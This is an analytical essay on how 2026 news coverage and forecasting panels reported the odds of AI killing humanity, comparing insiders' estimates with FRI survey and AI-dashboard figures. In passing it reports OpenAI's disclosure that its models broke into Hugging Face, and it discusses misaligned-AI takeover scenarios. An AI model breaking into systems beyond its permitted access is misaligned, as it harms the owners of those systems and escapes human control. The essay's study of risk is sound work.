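On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. He wrote on X that Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, were "gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He gave no probability. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems pursue human aims, replied that Coxon was right and put his own estimate of the chance of AI killing all humans at ">10% within the next decade". CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* quotes both posts at length.

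Hubinger added that current models pose a low risk. He worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that AI could cause extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" within a few years and that senior employees tended to be more concerned, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds*.

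Insiders had said such things for years. Nolan (2026) told Fortune readers in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that it was new for people still working at Anthropic to publicly endorse the warning.

Hubinger's forecast is more precise than most statements of p(doom) because it specifies an outcome and a deadline. It has no upper limit, though, so ">10%" could mean 11% or 60%. It is also far above the medians of the 2022 tournament. Spread evenly over ten years, 10% is about 1% a year. The AI experts' 3% by 2100 is about 0.04% a year, 27 times lower, and the superforecasters' 0.38% is about 0.005% a year, more than 200 times lower. The calculation is rough, since few people expect the danger to be spread evenly.

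### Seven stories side by side

The table below compares seven stories from the nine days after the resignation. The stories were hand-picked, so they show how particular writers handled the odds but not how common each approach was.

Scribner (2026) explained the debate for Axios on 9 September in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, and the Los Angeles Times published *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) two days later. Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?* is a republished Wall Street Journal explainer by Sam Schechner, and Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* is a republished CNN story. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* collects the views of five worried people. Attack of the Fanboy's *Why Did Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resign?* is a short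 news item citing CNBC's reporting. The Ringer's *The AI Apocalypse Bracket* (2026) is a comic essay by Brian Phillips.

| Story | Whose odds | Date and definition | Group forecast or survey beside the odds | Account of the disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scribner, for Axios | Roman Yampolskiy 99.99%, Elon Musk about 20%, Dario Amodei 10–25%, Geoffrey Hinton 10–20% | No dates; a note that "doom" has several meanings | A chart of experts' odds of "catastrophic harm" by 2030 | Scattered guesses, with no scientific way to find the answer |
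| Los Angeles Times | Hubinger, more than 10% | Extinction; "this decade" in the summary, "within the next decade" in the text | None | Doomers against optimists, and cynics who suspect a business motive |
| Hindustan Times, from the Wall Street Journal | Hubinger, over 10%; Amodei, 25% | Extinction in a decade for Hubinger; things going "really, really badly", undated, for Amodei | None | Critics suspect companies of seeking helpful regulation or publicity |
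| Scripps News, from CNN | Hubinger, more than 10% | Extinction within 10 years | None | Critics ask for evidence and a mechanism; one blames the outlook of programmers |
| International Business Times | Hinton 10%, Hubinger more than 10%, Amodei 10–25%, Eliezer Yudkowsky near certainty | A decade for Hinton and Hubinger; outcomes vary | None | "Different numbers on the same claim" |
| Attack of the Fanboy, citing CNBC | Hubinger, more than 10% | Death of all humans in the next decade | None | No critic appears |
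| The Ringer | Hubinger, more than 10% | Everyone dead within the next decade | None beside Hubinger's figure | Jokes about coverage in which some experts say one thing and others another |

Five of the seven stories contain no figure from any panel, survey or group of forecasters. Scribner's article has a survey chart from researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland, but it shows the chance of catastrophic harm, not extinction. The experts gave a 21.5% chance of such harm from dangerous AI capabilities between 2025 and 2030, and 12.8% from false information, the lowest bar. "Catastrophic" almost certainly means something much milder than extinction here, since the experts gave false information about a one-in-eight chance of causing it by 2030. The 2022 tournament's AI experts gave only a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe killing a tenth of humanity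 by 2100. In an article about how AI could kill everyone, readers could easily take the 21.5% as support for the insiders' odds.

Scribner also opened by reporting that researchers had acknowledged a "non-zero chance" of AI killing off humanity in the next decade. That is true but much weaker than what Hubinger wrote, because even one in a million, the superforecasters' median for extinction from AI by 2030, is a non-zero chance.

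### Only the worried gave numbers

Nearly all the percentages in the table come from people who think the danger is serious. The sceptics in these stories gave reasons for their doubts. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, wrote on X that any guess was a wild one and that doom was "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", but Scribner had no percentage from him to print. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning, and Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, disputed the doomsday scenarios in the CNN story but gave no odds.

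A reader who looked only at the numbers would therefore think expert opinion runs from about 10% to near certainty. The tournament's superforecasters were mostly sceptics who did give a number. Including their 0.38% and the AI experts' 3% would have extended the range well below 10%. Those forecasts would not have proved Hubinger wrong, since he was writing four years later.

A group figure would also have helped readers check what Coxon and Marks wrote. Hubinger's odds were his own, and Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* carried a clear warning that they were not Anthropic's official estimate. But Coxon described what "the people building AI" believe, and Marks described how concern varies with seniority. A survey can test claims like these about a group's opinions. Readers were not told that half of the tournament's AI experts gave 3% or less, or that Anthropic's staff may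 well be more worried than those experts, because they chose to join a company known for its concern about safety.

The International Business Times article shows how hard it is to compare insiders' odds without definitions. Its writer called Hinton's 10%, Hubinger's figure, Amodei's 10–25% and Yudkowsky's near certainty different numbers on the same claim, that AI is not on a safe course. But the estimates are of different things. Hinton and Hubinger gave odds that all humans will die within a decade. Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that everyone will die if anybody builds superhuman AI with present methods. Someone could agree with him and still think nobody will build it soon.

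The estimate from Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is the hardest to classify because news outlets described it differently. International Business Times reported his 10–25% as the chance of a civilisational catastrophe, and Scribner's piece reported it as the chance of "a catastrophic outcome". In February 2024, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* gave the same range as the chance that AI could destroy humanity. The difference matters because the tournament's AI experts thought a catastrophe was four times as likely as extinction.

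Hinton told the BBC that 10% did not seem unreasonable, but he also told CNN that anybody who gives such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess", which is the best reason to distrust his number. International Business Times printed the two remarks several paragraphs apart. The second could mean that nobody knows the odds, but the writer went on to conclude that five experts consider the risk large enough to act on. The article included all five because they had given warnings, so their agreement on that point is unsurprising.

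### What critics said instead

The CNN story best explained why people disagree. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, insisted he meant that literally everyone would die. Xing replied that building a virus is like building a Lego model without instructions, where one misplaced piece ruins the whole thing. Xing also said that laws and supply controls already stop most people from making chemical weapons whose recipes are public. Soares thought these details didn't matter, because an AI able to improve itself would find methods that people cannot imagine.

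Participants in the tournament argued over much the same points, but they also had to give probabilities. CNN gave its readers the arguments but only one probability, from one side.

Khlaaf objected that scientific claims must be open to disproof. Hubinger's claim is open to disproof in one sense, because it has a deadline, but survival would be weak evidence against it. If humanity is still here in 2036, that will favour a one-in-a-million forecast of extinction over a 10% forecast by only about 1.1 to 1.

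The Wall Street Journal explainer's section on who disagrees is mostly about motives. David Sacks, an investor who informally advises President Trump, accused Anthropic of wanting rules that would hobble smaller competitors, and others saw the warnings as marketing. Coxon doesn't fit this theory well. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reported that he left two months before any of his shares would have vested and told Axios he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. Hubinger still works at Anthropic, so the suspicion is more reasonable in his case. But motives cannot account for much of the disagreement in general. The forecasts of the tournament's two groups differed by a factor of eight after months of arguing under mostly anonymous usernames, where a high forecast had no marketing value.

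### How the figure changed as it travelled

Coxon's "end of the decade" and Hubinger's "next decade" end about six years apart, and several writers mixed them up. The summary above the Los Angeles Times story applied the 10% to "this decade", which shortens a ten-year period to little more than four years and more than doubles the risk per year. Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Safety Researcher Quits, Warns AI Could Kill All Humans By 2036*, made the opposite swap by giving Hubinger's date to Coxon. The headline also wrongly called Coxon a safety researcher, when he had worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a model. Even Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, a newsletter piece against taking the number seriously, wrongly gave its deadline as 2030.

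News stories also dropped or reversed the "more than" in Hubinger's estimate. The headline of Maxwell (2026), *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, leaves it out, which turns a minimum into an estimate. An earlier CNN report, in Scripps News' *‘Gambling with our lives’*, had Hubinger putting the chance at *under* 10%, which is compatible with the superforecasters' 0.38% and so removes the disagreement.

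These are small slips made under deadline, and most of the stories got the number right. The slips matter more when a story quotes only one estimate. A second estimate beside it, with its own date, would at least have given readers a reason to notice that the date was part of the forecast.

### Why the forecasters might be missing

The most likely explanation is that reporters treated the resignation as the news. It involved a named person who had given up money and was in dispute with a famous company, while the medians from 2022 offered nothing similar. Tom's Guide's *How AI 'Could kill us all'* reported that Coxon's warning had 164.8 million views. Nolan's account of what was new supports this focus on the resignation, but it is only an inference that the forecasters were left out for the same reason.

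Reporters also tested the claims in the usual way, by asking the people and institutions involved for comment. CNBC sought comment from Anthropic and OpenAI, CNN asked Anthropic, which pointed to Hubinger's follow-up post, and CBS News asked Britain's AI Security Institute. This works well for checking a claim about how a company behaves. But a probability needs to be compared with another estimate of the same thing, which a press officer or government spokesperson is unlikely to supply.

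A named insider is also easier to quote. Hubinger gave the outcome, the odds and the deadline in two short sentences. To use the tournament's results, a reporter would have had to explain what a superforecaster is, why there are two medians, and why the forecasts were for 2030, 2050 and 2100 when Hubinger's was for 2036. A short news item has little room for that, though an explainer headlined with the question of whether there is really a 10% chance has more.

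The age of the figures would be a better reason for leaving them out of a story about a statement made that week. Participants gave their forecasts before ChatGPT existed, and both groups went on to underestimate AI progress. But newer figures existed. Bloomberg used forecasters' figures in the same weeks, and Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, cited recent forecasts made by AI systems, which put the chance of AI killing about a billion people by 2030 below 0.5%.

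Some writers may have thought that no estimate deserved the space. Phillips wrote that Hubinger seemed to have pulled his number out of thin air, and a writer who thinks that of all such estimates has no reason to look for more. Scribner told readers that there is no scientific way to work out the odds, but still listed four famous people's guesses.

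## Bloomberg in 2026: "nobody knows" and "probably not"

Most of the September stories that quoted Hubinger's "more than 10%" gave readers no group forecast to compare it with, but Bloomberg did. In a mid-September 2026 article, its writers asked whether AI will kill us all. They wrote that the best answer is that nobody knows, and the second best is that it probably won't, though the odds remain worryingly high. These phrases come from the Greek version on the news site Insider.gr, so Bloomberg's English wording may differ a little.

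The article's numbers came from a survey of AI experts and superforecasters that FRI had finished three months earlier. The two groups' estimates were much closer together in that survey than in the 2022 tournament.

### The panel that replaced the tournament

Bloomberg called polling by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) the best attempt it knew of to forecast the dangers of AI. The polling comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which FRI started in June 2025 and, according to its *Introducing LEAP*, will run for three years.

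LEAP's experts are a broader group than the tournament's. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the report on the panel's second survey, lists 277 experts: 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. The tournament had only 32 AI experts, many of whom FRI found through organisations that work on existential risk. The second survey also included 58 superforecasters, compared with about 89 in the tournament, and 1,022 members of the public.

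FRI drew the superforecasters from much the same pool as before. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), which describes the panel's methods, most of them earned the title in the original forecasting competition. The others did very well on Good Judgment Open, a year-round public forecasting site.

The tournament also demanded much more work than the panel. In the panel's first three surveys, the median expert spent 44 minutes on each, and the experts together wrote about 460,000 words of explanation, or fewer than 2,000 each if about 277 took part. Tournament participants wrote about 30,000 words each on average over four months, and they had to defend their numbers to people who disagreed, which panel members don't have to do. The lack of debate may matter less than it seems, since months of argument changed the tournament's forecasts so little.

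Bloomberg said the project measures forecasters' accuracy over time. That is true of questions with early deadlines, but nobody will be able to score the 2100 forecasts the article quotes.

### What the groups forecast in the spring

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the panel's ninth survey from 19 May to 10 June 2026. One question was about an AI catastrophe, which FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines much as the tournament did, as the death of a tenth of humanity within five years. Bloomberg printed both groups' medians for all three dates. The last two columns are calculated from those medians.

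| AI catastrophe | AI experts | Superforecasters | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.3% | 0.1% | 3 to 1 | 0.2 points |
| By 2050 | 2% | 0.88% | 2.3 to 1 | 1.1 points |
| By 2100 | 5% | 2.4% | 2.1 to 1 | 2.6 points |

These numbers are for catastrophe, but Bloomberg's question, "Will AI kill us all?", is about extinction. A catastrophe in FRI's sense could leave almost nine in ten people alive. FRI's post on the survey has no forecast of extinction. If extinction still made up the same share of each group's catastrophe figure as in the tournament, the new medians would imply roughly 1.3% and 0.4% for extinction by 2100. That is only a guess, but it would make "probably not" a safer answer than the printed numbers suggest. Without an extinction forecast, the survey also can't show whether the eightfold gap on extinction that many writers reported in 2023 has changed.

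The survey's timing is another problem. Bloomberg wrote that the doomers' fears had reached the general public over the previous two months, beginning with OpenAI's disclosure in July that its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. The survey closed a month before that attack. Bloomberg did write that FRI had asked in late spring, so a careful reader could work this out, but it used the forecasts as if they judged the summer's events.

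By then FRI had published newer figures, which came from AI models. On 11 September it launched a dashboard on which four leading models forecast the same kind of catastrophe. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives the models' median on 10 September as 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. Each figure is higher than the experts' median in the spring, and the one for 2100 is more than twice as high. This doesn't show that the summer's news had doubled the risk, because the models had given no public forecast in May to compare with, and they disagreed with one another. For 2050, Anthropic's Opus 5 gave 1.5% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave 7.5%. FRI takes the models' forecasts seriously because one AI model had matched superforecasters on FRI's forecasting benchmark in July. It remains uncertain whether skill on questions with known answers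 carries over to forecasts for 2100.

### From nearly sixfold to twofold

Bloomberg didn't compare the new figures with those of 2022, but readers who remembered the earlier coverage could easily do so.

| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2022 tournament | 2026 panel |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 12% | 5% |
| Superforecasters | 2.13% | 2.4% |
| Ratio | 5.6 to 1 | 2.1 to 1 |
| Difference | 9.9 points | 2.6 points |

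The gap narrowed almost entirely because the experts' figure fell by seven percentage points, while the superforecasters' rose by only about a quarter of a point. FRI had replaced the small group of experts from 2022 with a much larger and more varied one.

It would be surprising if AI experts had really become less worried since 2022, because FRI's scoring showed that both groups had underestimated AI progress, and the panel's members associate faster progress with more danger. The superforecasters, whom FRI recruited in much the same way both times, became very slightly more worried. So the experts' lower estimates are more likely due to a change in which experts took part.

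Two other figures support the same reading. In the tournament, specialists in other risks put extinction from AI at 2%, against 3% for the AI experts, so including them would probably have lowered the median even at the time. The experts' median for a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 also halved, from 20% in the tournament to 10% in the panel, which looks more like the result of asking a calmer group of people than of a change of opinion about AI in particular. But the 20% came from the tournament's experts in all fields, so the two groups don't match there either.

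The wording probably explains less, since FRI kept the 10% threshold and the five-year window. Unlike in the main tournament questions, though, FRI asked the panel for forecasts under different assumptions about AI progress. Considering slow and fast scenarios may change people's overall forecasts, but nobody has tested by how much.

To show that people changed their minds, FRI would need answers from the same people at both times. It has made that kind of comparison within the panel, where the eighth survey repeated a question from the first about how AI's impact will compare with that of earlier technologies. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that 74% of participants stayed within one point of their first answer, 15% went up by more than that and 11% went down. Among experts who answered both times, the share who thought "technology of the century" the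 likeliest description rose from 38% to 53%. These are real changes of opinion, on balance towards expecting more from AI. FRI has no such matched comparison between the tournament and the panel.

A writer could therefore report that a broad panel of AI experts in 2026 gave less than half the figure that a small group of specialists gave in 2022, but the evidence doesn't show that experts have become less worried.

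### Twice as high, or five times

FRI also asked for forecasts that assumed either slow or rapid AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or beat the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. Bloomberg reported that the odds "roughly doubled" for both groups when they assumed rapid progress. That phrase fits some of the experts' medians but not others.

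| Experts' median for an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Rapid compared with no assumption | 3.3 times | 2.5 times | 2 times |
| Rapid compared with slow | 12.5 times | 5 times | 5 times |

The experts' odds exactly double for 2100 and more than triple for 2030, the date in Bloomberg's most striking sentence. FRI headlined a roughly fivefold increase because it compared rapid progress with slow progress, not with the ordinary forecast. Both figures are correct, but a reader who saw one in Bloomberg and the other in FRI's post could well think one was wrong.

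The choice of comparison affects the message. "Doubled" suggests that the speed of AI progress matters somewhat, while the 12.5 figure suggests that, for the next few years, most of what worries the experts depends on it. The latter would be consistent with another finding in the Forecasting Research Institute's post, that the median expert attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is rapid and about 30% if it is slow.

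This doesn't prove that slowing AI down would cut the risk by the same factor. Someone who imagines rapid progress may also imagine careless companies and weak governments, and the higher forecast will include the risk from those. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) claims only that the scenarios allow it to "partially identify" the extra risk. After the panel's launch, commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum, including titotal, criticised how FRI had reported an earlier scenario question, which asked participants to predict the panel's own later judgement. FRI revised both its report and its post.

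Bloomberg did report the most useful finding in this part of the survey, that optimists and pessimists agreed speed matters because slower progress gives society time to adapt. Readers can easily miss this agreement in stories mainly about how far apart the groups are.

### Comfort and alarm from the same number

Bloomberg told readers who wanted some optimism that trained forecasters, as a group, are less concerned about AI than the AI community is. But its writers added that a 1 in 1,000 chance of AI killing a tenth of humanity within four years is far from reassuring.

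That 1 in 1,000 is the superforecasters' figure, the lower of the two. Using it strengthens the argument, because the argument then doesn't depend on trusting the experts. A catastrophe means at least 800 million deaths, so a 0.1% chance amounts to at least 800,000 deaths on average, and the experts' 0.3% to at least 2.4 million. Bloomberg also cited Molly Kinder, who studies AI and the labour market and had pointed out that people regularly go to great lengths to avoid much less likely and much less harmful risks.

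The optimistic half is weaker. The people whom Bloomberg called the AI community included economists and think-tank staff, and AI researchers at the leading companies may be more worried than the panel's median, or less. Superforecasters are also not calmer about AI in general. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave it a 70% chance and the median expert 62%. The superforecasters also expected artificial general intelligence slightly sooner than the experts did, in 2047 against 2050. They differ from the experts on how likely AI is to go from causing a serious accident to killing hundreds of millions of people. Some panel members thought that smaller disasters would frighten governments into acting before things got that far,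 which may be why a forecaster would give the smaller disaster a high probability and the larger one a low probability.

The larger difficulty is how the two answers fit together. If nobody knows the odds, it isn't obvious why 1 in 1,000 should comfort or alarm anybody. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* makes the strongest form of this objection, arguing that such probabilities don't come from any validated model or method and that readers take them too seriously because they are numbers. One of its two writers, Arvind Narayanan, advises FRI on the panel, which he considers extremely valuable. This is consistent with his objection, which concerns forecasts of existential risk, because most of the panel's questions are on subjects such as cybercrime losses and will have answers within a few years.

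Bloomberg's worry can hold even if forecasters know little about the risk, though. If the true chance were ten times lower than the superforecasters' median, the average loss would still be 80,000 lives. The worry would fade only if the median were thousands of times too high. An error that large isn't absurd, since members of the public once cut their estimates of extinction by a factor of 600,000 after seeing a list of rare events. But the median could also be too low, and if it were low by a factor of ten, the true chance would be 1%.

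"Probably not" is even easier to defend. The experts' median estimates for an AI catastrophe are all 10% or lower, even the one for 2100 under rapid progress, and Hubinger's figure of more than 10% is also compatible with "probably not". Most of the worried people, apart from those who think doom nearly certain, agree with the phrase but think the remaining chance is much too high, so it favours the sceptics less than it seems to.

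Bloomberg combines "nobody knows" with a mild version of "the risk is overstated", which it withdraws in the next sentence. It treats the gap as information about how worried to be and hardly asks why the gap exists, so little of the puzzle reading remains. That is a reasonable choice for a short article, and the article gave readers more to judge with than most of the September coverage because it included both groups, three dates and a definition.

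Bloomberg was less careful in pointing readers to a "similar" project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which it had covered in July. This was probably MIT FutureTech's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), apparently also the source of the chart in Scribner's explainer for Axios. Its 272 experts thought that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk were each more than 10% likely to be catastrophic on current trends. But the study defined "catastrophic" as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable harm. FRI's threshold requires about 800 times as many deaths, and financial losses alone cannot meet it. A reader who took the projects as similar would see one group of experts at over 10% and another at 0.3%, and might conclude that experts' estimates are worthless.

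The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) made a comparable slip when it announced its dashboard. To show that forecasts "vary wildly", it placed Amodei's 25%, which it described as the chance of human extinction within a few decades, beside its experts' 0.3% and 2% for a catastrophe. Extinction is a narrower outcome than catastrophe, so this description makes the gap look even larger than the numbers alone do. Other outlets had reported the same 25% as the chance of things going "really, really badly", which could include many outcomes short of extinction.

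Panelists may also differ over which deaths to attribute to AI, so two of them could expect the same number of deaths from the same causes and still give FRI different answers. One of the panel's optimists, quoted by Bloomberg, wrote that the most plausible paths to losses on this scale would probably involve human decisions, even if AI played a supporting role. Someone who thinks this way might count a pandemic that a terrorist designed with an AI model's help as a human crime. Others argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to disaster that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine, and they attributed more of the total risk to AI.

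## Columnists in 2026 who used the disagreement against the numbers

Some writers in 2026 took the disagreement between forecasters as a reason to put the numbers aside, whereas Bloomberg's writers used the numbers while admitting that nobody knows the odds of an AI catastrophe. On 21 September The Irish Times ran a column about the philosopher Carissa Véliz, who thinks predictions of disaster vary widely because nobody has any idea how likely it is. Two days later the economist Tim Harford asked in the Financial Times what a sensible estimate would look like. In her newsletter, Amanda Shendruk dismissed the estimates as hunches. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reissued a 2024 essay in which they reject the estimates as a guide for governments, and the political commentator Richard Hanania asked what a non-expert is supposed to do with them.

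These writers reach a similar conclusion by different arguments. Véliz and Hanania rely on the disagreement among forecasters. Harford mainly objects that nobody can score a forecast of extinction, and Shendruk, Narayanan and Kapoor object that such forecasts have no method behind them. These last two objections would hold even if every forecaster gave the same figure.

### The experts missing from the Irish Times column

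The Irish Times columnist compared two results. In 2023, nine "expert forecasters" put the probability of an AI catastrophe killing most of humanity by 2200 at 30.5%. Another study, which involved 89 superforecasters "and other experts", reported a 2.1% chance of an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of the population, and a 0.38% chance of extinction, by the end of the century.

The second study is the 2022 tournament, and both figures the columnist quoted from it are the superforecasters' medians. The columnist presented them as the answer of everyone who took part and left out the AI experts' 12% and 3%. Readers saw nine people at 30.5% and a large, apparently united group at 2.1%, a factor of fourteen lower. They could not have known that the larger group was divided, or that its AI experts had put the chance of a catastrophe at almost six times the superforecasters' figure.

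The 30.5% is hard to check because the column doesn't name the nine forecasters or their study, explain who chose them, or define the catastrophe beyond the deaths. With only nine forecasters, the choice of whom to include can largely determine the answer. *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience*, a newsletter post from April 2026, warns that people can use forecasting as propaganda by choosing forecasters who already share their view.

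The number isn't an outlier, though. Samotsvety (2022), a forecasting group whose members mostly earned their places through strong records on public forecasting sites, asked eleven of its forecasters about a takeover by misaligned AI. Their combined estimate was a 25% chance by 2100, calculated by dropping the highest and lowest answers and taking the geometric mean of the remaining odds. Individual answers ran from 3% to 91.5%. The five who had not been heavily involved in effective altruism before they joined gave a combined 14%, which suggests that recruitment affects estimates among good forecasters too. Samotsvety's survey differs from the one in The Irish Times in year, headcount, outcome and deadline, so the two should not be treated as one estimate.

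| Who | Estimate | Outcome | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine forecasters in The Irish Times | 30.5% | An AI catastrophe kills most of humanity | 2200 |
| Samotsvety | 25% | Misaligned AI takes over, if no other catastrophe comes first | 2100 |
| Tournament's AI experts | 12% | AI kills at least 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 |
| Tournament's superforecasters | 2.13% | The same | 2100 |
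| Tournament's AI experts | 3% | AI leaves about 5,000 people or fewer alive | 2100 |
| Tournament's superforecasters | 0.38% | The same | 2100 |

Some of the spread comes from differences between the questions. The nine forecasters' estimate covered an extra century. If they thought the danger was the same every year from 2023 to 2200, their 30.5% would come to about 15% by 2100, and the factor of fourteen between them and the superforecasters would fall to about seven. That assumption is crude, since most worried people expect the danger to be greatest in the coming decades, which would make the figure for 2100 higher. The outcomes also differ, because the death of "most of humanity" is much worse than the death of a tenth. The forecasters do disagree, but readers can't tell by how much from the two numbers in the column.

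The columnist also changed the date in an estimate by Anthropic's Evan Hubinger, writing that he had given a more than 10% chance of everyone dying by 2030. Hubinger had written "within the next decade". The columnist ends by joking that humanity's odds of still existing by 2030 are almost 90%. If the risk were 10% and spread evenly over Hubinger's ten years, the chance of surviving to the end of 2030 would be about 96%. The joke depends on Hubinger's number, though the columnist argues that such numbers mean little.

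### Clueless, but probably closer

Véliz, who teaches philosophy at Oxford and wrote *Prophecy*, a book on prediction and power, thought the superforecasters were probably closer to the truth. She also thought that predictions are all over the place "because we are clueless", and that we can therefore learn little about the world from them.

If nobody has a clue, 0.38% is no better a guess than 30.5%, so it is difficult to hold that view and also prefer the lower figure. Anyone who prefers it must have some reason, such as the superforecasters' record or the many predicted apocalypses that never came. Those are respectable reasons, but they are also evidence, which means the numbers aren't pure noise.

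The record is also a weaker reason than it looks. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* (2023) points out that people who practise on short-term questions may pick up habits that fail over longer periods. One example is the rule that things will change more slowly than you think, which helps with questions about next year but could mislead badly on questions about 2100.

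The tournament gives some support to the argument that disagreement shows ignorance. The two groups agreed about natural disasters, which have a geological record, but their estimates differed by a factor of eight on AI, which has none. Forecasters seem to disagree more when they have less data. But ignorance alone would not explain why the AI experts' estimates were higher for catastrophe as well as extinction. In the later Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) study of worried and sceptical forecasters, much of the dispute was about when the harm would come. Those forecasters held different views about timing, and one of those views may be right.

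Véliz gave The Irish Times several other reasons why people differ: appetite for risk, emotional intelligence, historical perspective and, for some, marketing. Appetite for risk would ordinarily affect what a person does about a danger more than how likely they think it is, though she also argued that predictions are wishful and that what people want affects what they expect. These reasons would make some people's estimates worse than others' without making every estimate worthless, so they are a reason to ask who made an estimate.

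Véliz also objects that panic over the forecasts increases the danger, because frightened people freeze or hand power to those who promise safety. That could happen, but she gave no example of it, and FRI's study has a small piece of evidence against it. Three of its worried participants lowered their forecasts because the public and politicians had reacted so strongly to GPT-4. Their reasoning fits Véliz's remark that the future "gets produced" rather than predicted quite well, since a forecast about 2100 is partly a guess about what people will do before then.

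### Harford and the forecast that nobody can score

Harford began with Tetlock's finding that pundits often made predictions too vague for anyone to prove wrong. Tetlock's remedy was to specify a precise outcome and a deadline, then wait. Harford wrote drily that this is "not wholly satisfactory as a tactic" when the outcome is the death of all humans.

He also thought that many predictions aren't sincere attempts to foresee anything. Some are small talk, some are bids for attention, and some protect the person who makes them. One of his examples, taken from Véliz's book, is the astrologer of Louis XI of France. The king planned to have the astrologer killed and asked him to foretell his own death. The astrologer saved his life by answering that he would die three days before the king.

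Harford told the story of a computer company whose planners forecast world demand for computing power, in millions of instructions per second, but gave too little thought to whether people would buy that power as mainframes or as laptops and game consoles. Even an accurate forecast would not have saved them. A p(doom) figure on its own has the same defect, because 3% covers a rogue system, an engineered plague and a war between automated armies, and a government would prepare differently for each.

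The objection that extinction forecasts can't be scored is stronger because it doesn't depend on forecasters disagreeing. It also applies to the sceptics' numbers, so a columnist who uses it to set aside Hubinger's 10% has to set aside the superforecasters' reassuring 0.38% too.

### A dashboard of AI forecasts

Harford then turned to a project meant to get round the objection, the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO). The Forecasting Research Institute launched this public dashboard, on which AI models forecast disasters instead of people, on 11 September.

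FRI uses the four eligible models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI ability, and allows only one model from each family. At launch these were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. Each model gives a probability for each event, over periods from the next six months to 2100. FRI publishes the equally weighted median, which is the midpoint of the two middle forecasts.

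FRI asks about a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity from any cause, and separately about one in which AI is the immediate cause. The models' forecast for the AI-caused catastrophe is 0.01% within twelve months. For later dates, the table compares the models' forecasts with those of the experts on FRI's human panel, who answered similar questions in the spring. The last column shows the difference between the two.

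| | Catastrophe caused by AI | Catastrophe from any cause | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI models, by 2050 | 6% | 8.5% | 2.5 points |
| Human experts, by 2050 | 2% | 4.2% | 2.2 points |
| AI models, by 2100 | 12.3% | 19% | 6.7 points |
| Human experts, by 2100 | 5% | 10% | 5 points |

The subtraction is rough, because the difference between two questions' medians need not match any forecaster's view. Still, the models' and the people's risk estimates seem fairly close for wars, plagues and everything else up to 2050, though the models' estimate for AI is three times as high.

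Harford reported the chance of AI killing "a billion-ish people" as less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. The first figure matches FRI's 0.47%, but the second is lower than the 6% in the launch post. His 8.5% for a catastrophe from any cause is the same as FRI's. The dashboard changes as news comes in, so the AI figure may have dropped in the twelve days before his column appeared, or he may have made a mistake.

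Harford was interested in the rest of the dashboard. FRI also asks the models about smaller harms, such as human-caused epidemics, cyberattacks and AI systems acting against their users' aims. Some of those forecasts can be checked fairly soon, and he thought we might learn something from them about the larger risks.

They might, but FRI's thresholds complicate this. An event can reach a threshold through deaths or through an equivalent amount of illness or financial damage, with 100,000 deaths counted as $220 billion, or $2.2 million per death. A run of expensive cyberattacks could fill the record of smaller harms without killing anyone, and that record would be weak evidence about the odds of losing 800 million people. The panel's human forecasts already show that the odds of smaller and larger harms can be only loosely connected. The superforecasters thought a smaller AI disaster by 2050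 more likely than the experts did, but they gave lower odds of a catastrophe. If the smaller disaster happens, both groups will have been roughly right, and nobody will know any better which to believe about the larger one.

AIRO does include one near-term forecast. On 10 September the models' median prediction for the top score on the capabilities index on 10 March 2027 was 176. FRI then asked each model to suppose faster progress, at the 75th percentile of its own forecast. The models' estimates of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a combined factor of 1.42, which would raise 0.47% to about 0.67%. Anyone will be able to check the forecast of 176 in March, but not the factor of 1.42.

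### Why trust a model's forecast?

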